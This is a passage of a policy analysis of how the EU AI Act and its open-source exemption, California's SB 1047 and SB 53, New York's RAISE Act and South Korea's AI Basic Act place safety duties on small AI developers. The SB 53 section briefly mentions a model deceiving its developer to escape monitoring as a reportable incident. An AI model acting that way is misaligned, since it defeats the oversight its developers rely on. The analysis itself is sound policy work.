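The same comments opposed heavier duties for large developers, arguing that "entity size is not necessarily a risk factor" and that the costs would reach the small companies that build on large developers' models. That is a reasonable argument, but it also implies that a model is not safe just because the company behind it is small. It therefore supports equal duties for equally capable models more than it supports relief for SMEs.

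appliedAI Institute for Europe was less critical of the third draft but doubted its drafters' claim that the safety chapter was "newcomer friendly". It expected compliance to require significant money and staff. It also noticed that many concessions for SMEs in the second draft's copyright section had disappeared from the third. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, another response to the third draft, regretted a change that could affect small providers indirectly. The second draft had encouraged companies other than SMEs to share their evaluations, while the third discouraged sharing. The final chapter recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but does not require anyone to do it.

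The drafters may have offered so little because they did not expect small companies to need it. The third draft assumed that only a few companies would have models with systemic risk, and according to appliedAI Institute for Europe, the chairs expected between 5 and 15, all with ample resources. The European Commission also says the final chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The institute wanted the AI Office to reconsider whether the duties were proportionate if they came to cover many more companies, particularly European ones. ACT cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that a lesser-known company can catch up quickly, and concluded that SMEs should prepare for the rules now.

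### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to extend several SME measures to small mid-caps (SMCs), so that companies that outgrow SME status would face a smaller jump in obligations. They reasoned that SMCs grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork. Most of the extended measures concern high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

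SMEs and SMCs that provide high-risk systems can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and certification bodies must accept. They can also scale their quality management, the internal procedures for keeping a product compliant, to their size, but they must still achieve the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. This is close to the third option in the previous section, in which a small provider reaches the same safety result by a simpler procedure.

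The amendment also lets SMEs, but not SMCs, comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, which only companies with fewer than ten staff could do before. To qualify, an SME must have no partner or linked companies. This is stricter than the general definition of an SME, so a start-up in which another company holds 30% may still be an SME but cannot use the simplified approach.

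The remaining measures for SMCs include official guidance that considers their needs, lower maximum fines for some breaches, and priority access to a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that the AI Office may set up. The sandbox would be for AI systems, including those built on a provider's own model.

The amendment does not reduce model providers' duties, because it leaves Articles 53, 55 and 56(5) unchanged. A company with 500 staff and €100 million in sales that makes software for screening job applicants can use the simplified form when the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. But if it trains a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it has the same Article 55 duties as before the amendment.

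The amendment makes it clearer who can use the Code's concessions. The Code's safety chapter offered relief to SMCs a year before the Act mentioned them, but it did not define the term. Where Article 3 of the Act defines a term, the chapter uses that definition, and Article 3 now defines both SMEs and SMCs.

The Parliament and Council also withdrew the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a formal implementing act. They explained that the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require the AI Office to treat a provider that follows the Code as compliant unless the Office could show otherwise. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but a small company that signs the Code and uses its concessions cannot be certain that it has met the Act's requirements.

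### Fines

The Act protects small companies from large fines when they provide AI systems, but not when they provide models. Article 99 sets the maximum fine for most breaches concerning systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to SMEs. The 2026 amendment extended the lower figure for these breaches to SMCs. For prohibited practices, such as offering an app designed to make fake nude images of real people, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and only SMEs get the lower figure.

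Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, also sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the higher figure applies to every provider. The amendment did not change this. The table shows the maximum fine for three companies with different turnovers.

| Type of breach | SME, €20 million | SMC, €100 million | Large company, €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 99) | €1.4 million | €35 million | €70 million |
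| Most other breaches concerning AI systems (Article 99) | €0.6 million | €3 million | €30 million |
| Breach of a model provider's duties (Article 101) | €15 million | €15 million | €30 million |

The SME in the table could be fined up to three-quarters of its annual turnover for breaching a model provider's obligations, while the large company could be fined at most 3%. The SME's maximum fine is also 25 times the maximum it would face for an ordinary breach concerning an AI system.

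A start-up that offers a chatbot built on its own model could face both scales of fines. The AI Office usually supervises both the chatbot and the model, and it applies Article 99 to the chatbot and Article 101 to the model. The start-up's SME status would limit the fine for failing to tell users that they were talking to a machine, but not the fine for failing to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

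These are maximum fines, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider proportionality and the gravity and duration of the breach, so it could fine a small company far less than €15 million. But the Act leaves any reduction to the Commission's judgement, whereas Article 99 guarantees an SME the lower maximum.

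## The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties. Article 53(2) removes two of the four lower-level duties in Article 53, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of any size can use the exemption unless their model has systemic risk. The Act does not exempt model providers from any duty for being small.

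### Duty by duty

The table lists the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text with the 2026 amendments, and in Articles 54 and 55.

| Duty | What it involves | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Recording how the provider trained and tested the model, for the AI Office to see on request | Lifted | Applies |
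| Downstream information, Article 53(1)(b) | Explaining the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements to companies that build on it | Lifted | Applies |
| EU representative, Article 54 | Appointing a contact in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from data mining | Applies | Applies |
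| Training summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Publishing a summary of the training content on the AI Office's template | Applies | Applies |
| Safety duties, Article 55 | Evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and securing it | Does not apply | Applies |

The exemption lifts two duties for providers in the EU and three for providers outside it, which would otherwise need a representative in the EU. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the AI Office why. When a foreign provider is exempt, the AI Office has no representative to contact or to alert it to a suspected breach.

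Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The legislators explained in *Recital 104* of the AI Act that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the provider respected copyright. Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models, thought the copyright policy was disproportionately hard for open developers, who release their models for any use in many countries at once.

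An exempt provider must also still cooperate with the Commission when it asks for information or evaluates the model.

According to the same recital, openness alone does not justify exempting a model with systemic risk. Publishing a model's parameters may let others study it, but it does not oblige anyone to evaluate the model or reduce its risks, and the provider cannot recall the copies if someone later finds a danger. Such a model also loses its exemption from the documentation duties, probably because the AI Office could hardly judge a provider's risk assessment without knowing how the model was built and tested.

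Crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold therefore adds more new duties for open-source providers than for closed ones. A closed provider adds the safety duties to paperwork it already does, while an open-source provider has to start both at once and may have kept poor records of the training run it now has to document.

### The conditions

The European Commission (2025) sets three conditions for the exemption in its guidelines. The provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, must not monetise it, and must publish its parameters along with information about its architecture and use.

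The licence has to let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider loses the exemption if any of these rights is missing. It can require users to credit it, or to share altered versions on the same terms. It can also check users' identities for security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The European Commission rejects licences that:

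- limit use to research or non-commercial purposes;
- forbid people to pass the model on;
- require an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Safety terms are harder to judge because one paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use beyond requiring users to credit the provider and distribute the model on matching terms, but a later one lets providers restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those restrictions must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using the model to design weapons would probably be allowed, but an acceptable-use policy that also banned lawful uses the provider found embarrassing probably would not.

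The ban on monetisation has a weaker legal basis than the other conditions, because Article 53(2) does not mention it. It comes from *Recital 103*, and neither recitals nor guidelines bind a court. The ban covers much more than charging for a download. A provider monetises its model if it gives academics free use but charges businesses, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model can be used only through the provider's own website and that site carries paid advertisements. Providers can still sell optional support, plug-ins or a premium version, as long as the model itself stays free and fully usable.

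The guidelines differ from the recital in two places. The recital treats paid technical support related to a model as monetisation, while the guidelines do so only if users cannot do without the support. The guidelines are stricter on personal data, which the recital lets a provider use to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines allow only for security. A company that collected email addresses to tell users about compatibility problems might therefore qualify under the recital but not under the guidelines.

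Company size matters in only one of these conditions, which is that sales between microenterprises (companies with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover or assets) do not count as monetisation. A microenterprise of eight people could charge one of six for its model and keep the exemption, but would lose it if it charged a hospital.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish information about use that covers at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and any technical instructions a company needs to build it into a product.

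These conditions have probably not changed since 2025, although the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The contents it describes, including the 10²³ FLOP threshold and the open-source exemption, match the text of 18 July 2025. In May 2026, the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only that text. The most likely explanation is that the firm got the year wrong.

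### Three licences

**Apache 2.0** is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the licensed work if they keep the notices that credit its authors. It grants all four rights, and Hugging Face expects both it and the similar MIT licence to qualify (*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, 2025). The guide's example of a partly exempt model is OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2. Software developers wrote Apache 2.0 and MIT for code. OpenMDW, a newer licence that Hugging Face also expects to qualify, covers a model's weights, data, software and documentation together (Osborne, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, 2025).

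Meta's Llama 3 licence lets most companies use and modify the model commercially without paying. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The European Commission lists this kind of cap as an unacceptable term, and Hugging Face classes the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as not exempt. The cap affects only a handful of companies, and a start-up could build on Llama 3 almost as freely as on OLMo 2. But Meta has all the Article 53 duties because of this clause, which is aimed at its largest rivals.

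CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that some developers use for model weights, lets people share and adapt a work only for non-commercial purposes. Because of this restriction, a model under the licence does not qualify for the exemption, and its provider must meet every Article 53 duty. A provider that also sells commercial licences to the model breaks the exemption's ban on monetisation as well.

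Non-commercial terms create a particular problem for universities. A laboratory might publish a model for research use only, to show that it is not selling a product. Wernick and Meding (2026) point out in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the laboratory would then lose the open-source exemption. The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding argue that this exemption covers using a model inside the laboratory or with research partners, but not publishing it, because uploading a model can count as placing it on the market.

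Hugging Face reads the Act more generously. Its guide says that developers have no duties for a model released mainly as a scientific artefact. It also suggests that sharing a model without making money from it may not be a commercial activity, so the developer would not be a provider. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, takes that approach to free software. But this cannot be true of every free model, because the open-source exemption covers only models that earn no money and would then have nothing to exempt. Wernick and Meding read "commercial" broadly enough to include universities. They accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first, but expect cautious legal departments to discourage publication until the Commission settles the question.

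### Does publication replace the paperwork?

The legislators gave two reasons for the exemption. The first was that open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. The second was that a provider that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information has already made it highly transparent, so further transparency duties add little. The second reason is easy to check by comparing what an exempt provider must publish with what it would have had to document without the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes both.

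| Information | Must an exempt provider publish it? | Do the lifted duties cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, including the weights | Yes | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for building the model into a product | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider trained and tested the model | No | Yes |
| Results of the provider's evaluations | No | Yes |
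| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |
| Origin and selection of the training data | Partly, in the training summary | Yes |

Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers run any test they like, examine the model's inner workings and publish what they find. A closed provider's technical documentation, by contrast, goes to the AI Office and may never become public. For questions about what the model does, the weights are often better evidence than the provider's own description.

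A model's weights do not show which dangers its provider tested for or what the tests found. If the provider discovered before release that the model gave useful advice on making a toxin, an outside researcher would have to repeat the work to learn the same thing. The legislators kept the requirement for a training summary because they accepted that weights reveal little about training data. The same reasoning applies to the provider's test results, but they lifted the duty to document those.

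The missing figure for computing power matters most, because it determines whether the exemption applies. Suppose a company publishes a model with 70 billion parameters. If it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company is exempt. If it used 30 trillion, the result is 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company must meet every duty in the Act's upper level. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but cannot tell from them how many tokens the company used. The company must notify the Commission if the model crosses the threshold. If it miscalculates or fails to report, the AI Office cannot look for the figure in the technical documentation, because the company did not have to write any. The AI Office would have to suspect a problem first and then ask the company for the figure.

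Downstream providers also lose information under the exemption. Article 53(1)(b) is meant to give them enough information to meet their own obligations under the Act. A start-up that makes recruitment software from a closed model is entitled to know where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, which could help it look for bias against some applicants. If it builds on an exempt model, it has to rely on the training summary and whatever else the provider chose to publish, though with enough staff it can test the model more thoroughly than it could test a closed one. The exemption can therefore shift some work from a large provider to a small company that uses its model.

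### The case from open-source developers

Even before the Act passed, open-source groups worried that the EU would regulate shared research as if it were a finished product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* summarised a joint paper with Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research group EleutherAI and others. The coalition warned that product rules would be incompatible with how individual developers and non-profits work, and could discourage them from publishing.

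The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* reports that the first draft of the Code of Practice contained problems that would have made compliance impossible for open-source projects. One concerned acceptable-use policies, which tell users what they may not do with a model. A developer whose licence allows any use has no such policy to document. The third draft made the policies optional, and Osborne notes that a provider could now answer "none exists". This is a reason to change a form that does not suit open models, but not a reason to let developers leave their test results undocumented.

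In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face argued that some of the documentation requirements were redundant for open models without systemic risk and added administrative work. This fairly describes the table rows marked "yes" in both columns. Hugging Face's earlier *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* observed that many of the Act's documentation practices were already common among open-source developers, who often publish "model cards" describing their models. If so, the exemption saves these developers little and mainly helps those who would document less without a requirement.

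Hugging Face regretted that the third draft reserved information about energy use, particular evaluations and the handling of personal data for national authorities, and argued that public disclosure would do more for safety and fair competition. An exempt provider does not normally have to disclose energy use or evaluations to anyone. The EU could apply Hugging Face's principle to open models by exempting only providers that publish a model card with their test results and training compute. Developers who already write good model cards would have little extra to do, and regulators and downstream companies could read the cards.

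The company was also unhappy that relief for small developers would not extend to models with systemic risk. It rejected the Code chairs' low estimate of how many companies would have such models, because small teams were increasingly matching the best systems by building on open work. In August 2025 its guide still listed no example of an open-source model with systemic risk. Mistral Large 2, which the guide classed as having systemic risk, had downloadable weights, but Mistral's standard licence restricted them to research and non-commercial use.

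The exemption could still be justified on economic grounds even if publication left gaps in transparency. This would require evidence that the three duties hinder open developers, and that the models gained through the exemption are worth more than the missing information. The same justification would cover providers of any size, since a large company's model can be as useful to researchers as a small company's.

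### Who gains from the exemption

Microsoft released its Phi-4 language model under the MIT licence and can probably claim the exemption for it if the information published with the model is complete. But a company of 12 people that sells access to its own closed model must meet every Article 53 duty.

The ban on monetisation can favour larger companies. Microsoft can give a model away and earn money from cloud computing and office software. A start-up whose only product is its model has to earn money from something connected with that model. It can sell optional hosting or support and remain exempt, but its licence lets any cloud company host the same model, perhaps at a lower price.

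The exemption also gives providers little reason to publish more than the minimum. Ai2 released OLMo 2's training data and code as well as its weights, but it gets the same exemption as a company that publishes only the weights, a description of the architecture and a few pages of instructions.

### False claims of openness

Some companies might claim the exemption without contributing much that others can use. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. They count conduct as avoision if it is lawful, defeats the purpose of the law and benefits the company financially. The Act was too new for them to find many actual cases, so they reasoned partly from precedents in other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption from international whaling rules.

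They call false openness "open-washing". A company might withhold parts of the technology or its documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form, or attach a restrictive licence. It could also publish a model that needs hardware few others can afford, or leave out safety filters and watermarking tools, so other companies would struggle to use the model lawfully in the EU. Yew and colleagues blamed open-washing on the Act's failure to define a free and open-source licence.

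The Commission's guidelines appeared a month later and closed some of these routes. A model no longer qualifies if it has a restrictive licence or lacks a description of its architecture or use. A provider may use a sign-up form for security checks, but the Commission treats any other use of the personal data as monetisation. Providers can still withhold their test results and training code, and the guidelines do not require a model to run on affordable hardware. Safety filters are a borderline case, because providers must describe the tools others need to integrate the model, but the guidelines do not mention filters or require providers to supply them.

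The incentive to claim the exemption depends on how much it saves. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. But the exemption lifts only two documentation duties and the appointment of a representative, so it must save far less than the full cost of compliance. A company that planned to sell a valuable model would have little reason to give it away just to avoid these duties. The incentive is stronger for a company that intends to publish the weights anyway and can gain the exemption by describing its licence as more open than it is.

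The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications. It does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems, or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots. According to Osborne, the remaining systems had no obligations under the Act in the first place. Yew and colleagues describe this exemption as total and call the Act's open-source exemptions generous. Osborne's warning to developers that the exemptions are "not blank cheques" fits the rules better.

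A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the model exemption, and the AI Office may examine that decision later. A downstream provider can file a reasoned complaint if it thinks a company has wrongly claimed to be exempt. That could help a start-up that asked for documentation and received none, although a small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

Yew and colleagues also want technical standards that specify what a provider must publish and how. Such standards could address missing components, but they would not stop a dominant company from publishing everything to weaken its competitors. By giving away a good model, the company may leave rivals unable to charge for theirs, a practice that some critics call "AI dumping". It can do this while meeting all three conditions. Withdrawing the exemption from large companies would hardly deter it, since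 the three administrative duties would be a small burden, but the small companies that build on its model would at least receive the documentation.

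## Thresholds by revenue and training cost in the United States and South Korea

The European Union places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, then lifts some of them for open-source models. California, New York and South Korea start their safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, a level most small developers never reach and ten times the threshold for the EU's heavier duties. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens would take just over 10²⁶ FLOP.

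The American laws also set financial thresholds, but they differ in whose money they count. The table applies each law to a hypothetical start-up that has 40 employees and $20 million in annual sales, and that spends $150 million on computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Duties of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | None | All |
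| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | The lighter set |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training such models | All |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | The lighter set |
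| AI Basic Act, South Korea (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | None | All the safety duties, if the model meets the further criteria |

### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to write a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut the model down, test it before release and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

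The bill covered a model only if it met both thresholds in the table, with the cost calculated at average cloud prices when training began. The supporters' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. That was a fair description in 2024, but this was because their models cost too little to train to be covered. The bill had no exemption for start-ups that could afford a very large training run.

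The cost test would also have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. H100 chips running at half their peak speed need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $112 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. If the price fell to $1.50, an equally dangerous model would cost $84 million to train and be exempt. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not have brought the cheaper model back under the bill because the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

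A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, would itself have become a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $34 million, so few start-ups would have come near the threshold. The EU's threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original model, which is close to California's fixed figure for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP but about ten times higher for one trained with 10²⁷.

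SB 1047 had no exemption for open models, though it limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. The safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing the model's safeguards. A developer that planned to publish its weights would therefore have had to consider what the model could do once someone had removed those safeguards. That is the right question for an open-weight model, but it is harder to answer reassuringly than the equivalent question about a model behind a company's own interface.

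### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting.

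The first objection is that the bill covered too little, and the second is that it covered too much. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports both, with over-breadth in the headline and "insufficiently broad" in the opening sentence. Both objections can hold if compute is a bad measure of danger that misses some dangerous models and includes some harmless ones, but they call for different changes.

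By itself, the objection about small models supports wider rules. Whether a small model can be as dangerous as a large one is a question of evidence, but if it can, somebody has to test small models too. A law that covers only large models still prevents the harm those models would have done. The objection would justify having no law only if the law made small models more dangerous, for instance because officials stopped watching them or developers began to train just below the threshold. Newsom hinted at the first possibility with his phrase about false security, but he offered no evidence for it.

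His second objection suggests regulating uses of AI instead of models, as France, Germany and Italy had proposed for the EU a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the state could not enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the systems themselves, so safety has to begin with development. He is surely right about the worst cases, because someone who wants help with a pathogen will not register with a regulator as a hospital using AI for diagnosis could.

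When Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he recruited experts the same day to advise the state. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, does nothing about small models. It keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and then uses revenue to reduce the number of companies with the fuller duties. It also drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown duty and the compulsory audit, which suggests that the burden of the duties mattered more to the veto than which models the bill covered.

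### SB 53

In the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that models from such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Under the law, a *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the training cost. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

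| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
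| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same |
| Make no misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and its compliance with its own framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation, and clear notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
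| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

For safety work, this tiering comes close to a full exemption. The start-up in the example could release a model as capable as any in the world after publishing a page that lists the model's languages and intended uses. It would not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities or tell anyone whether it had. It would have to report incidents, but most reportable incidents involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk.

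The last row shows that SB 53 does little to enforce even these duties. A small frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. Whistleblowers can sue, and prosecutors might be able to use California's general unfair competition law.

Large developers' duties in California are also modest compared with those in the EU. They write their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. The Act requires them to describe their approach to outside evaluation but not to have any done. A small developer is therefore spared less in California than it would be by an exemption from Article 55 in the EU.

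Revenue is an odd way to decide who can afford these duties. A company that has raised $2 billion but has no sales is in the lighter class. A laboratory whose sales jump from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 stays in that class until January 2028. SB 53 also counts an affiliate's revenue only where there is control, so the revenue of a large technology company with a 30% stake and no control is left out, whereas it would count under the EU's definition of an SME.

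The middle class may be small for now, because entering it takes roughly $100 million of computing. It will grow as computing gets cheaper, since SB 53 has no cost test that would exclude models that are cheaper to train. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" cover "well-resourced" developers. That phrase describes the target better than $500 million in revenue does. It would also give the department grounds to propose counting investors' money, though only the legislature can change the definition.

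SB 53 also dropped the separate test for fine-tuning. A start-up that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer under the law, because the definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The law could be read to cover the start-up, however, because its compute count includes both the original training and later modifications.

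### The RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. In her approval memo, she criticized "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The statute she signed based its threshold on the cost of computing, as Loring explained in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), though some accounts from that winter already gave the threshold as $500 million in revenue.

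The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Developers below that threshold had no duties under it. Those above it could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

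It also had a clause on distillation, which is training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This partly met Newsom's objection, because a small distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability. But the clause would have spared small companies. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would still have been $94 million below the threshold for a large developer. In practice the clause would have applied to the cheaper models of companies that already had duties for their expensive ones.

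Hochul signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's two classes almost word for word. The rewrite removed the distillation clause and the ban on risky deployment.

Moving from training cost to revenue changed which companies have the fuller duties. The start-up in the table, with its $150 million training run and $20 million in sales, went from the fuller duties to the lighter set. A company with $600 million in sales that trained its only frontier model for $80 million went from the lighter set to the fuller duties. Neither test is obviously better at sparing companies that would struggle to pay. For finding dangerous models, training cost at least has the advantage of measuring something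 about the model itself.

New York departs from California in a few places that matter to small developers:

- A frontier developer of any size has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days.
- The state charges the running costs of its new AI office to large developers only, which must also register every two years.
- The Act does not apply to accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI models.
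- The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, and the Act does not confine that power to large developers.

Penalties again apply only to large developers, and are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small developer has three days to report an incident but faces no fine under the Act if it misses the deadline.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

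South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns "high-impact" uses, such as health care and energy, and the labelling of AI-generated content. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 32 requires operators of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

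The Act left the threshold to a decree, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry set it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Compute alone may not be enough, because the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Neither depends on the operator's size, so a small company whose system meets all three criteria has the same Article 32 duties as a large one.

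A foreign company with no office in South Korea may need to appoint a local representative if it had 1 trillion won in total revenue the year before (about $662 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services (about $6.6 million) or a million daily users in the country. Unlike the EU, South Korea therefore exempts the smallest foreign companies from this rule, though the $6.6 million threshold would still cover many start-ups with a popular product.

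South Korea gives small companies help instead of exemptions. The Act's table of contents, in the version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), lists Article 17 on special support for small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 17-2 on the cost of using AI products and Article 18 on start-ups. The Act also provides for state-backed data centres that companies of every size can use. Most of this is industrial policy that helps small companies build or buy AI and only indirectly helps them carry out risk assessments. The clearest help with compliance is an official help desk that answers companies' questions about their duties.

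The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for companies of all sizes for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life. After the deferral ends, a company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly 0.02% of the $112 million that a training run at the threshold might cost. Because the penalty is so low, exempting small companies would make little difference to their finances.

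ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the Act's support programmes are biased towards small firms, which could keep South Korean companies from reaching the scale they need to compete abroad. It also calls the compute threshold blunt and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. Measuring performance, however, could cost a small developer more than the paperwork ITIF objects to.

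### Federal policy and the White House Accord

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act "barely more than a week" later. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress can override them, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does. In March 2026 Cooley still described the two states as acting in the absence of federal legislation, and Congress does not appear to have passed any since.

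Both states can let developers follow federal rules for reporting incidents instead of state ones, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict. A small developer would then have one set of reporting rules to learn, though it would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

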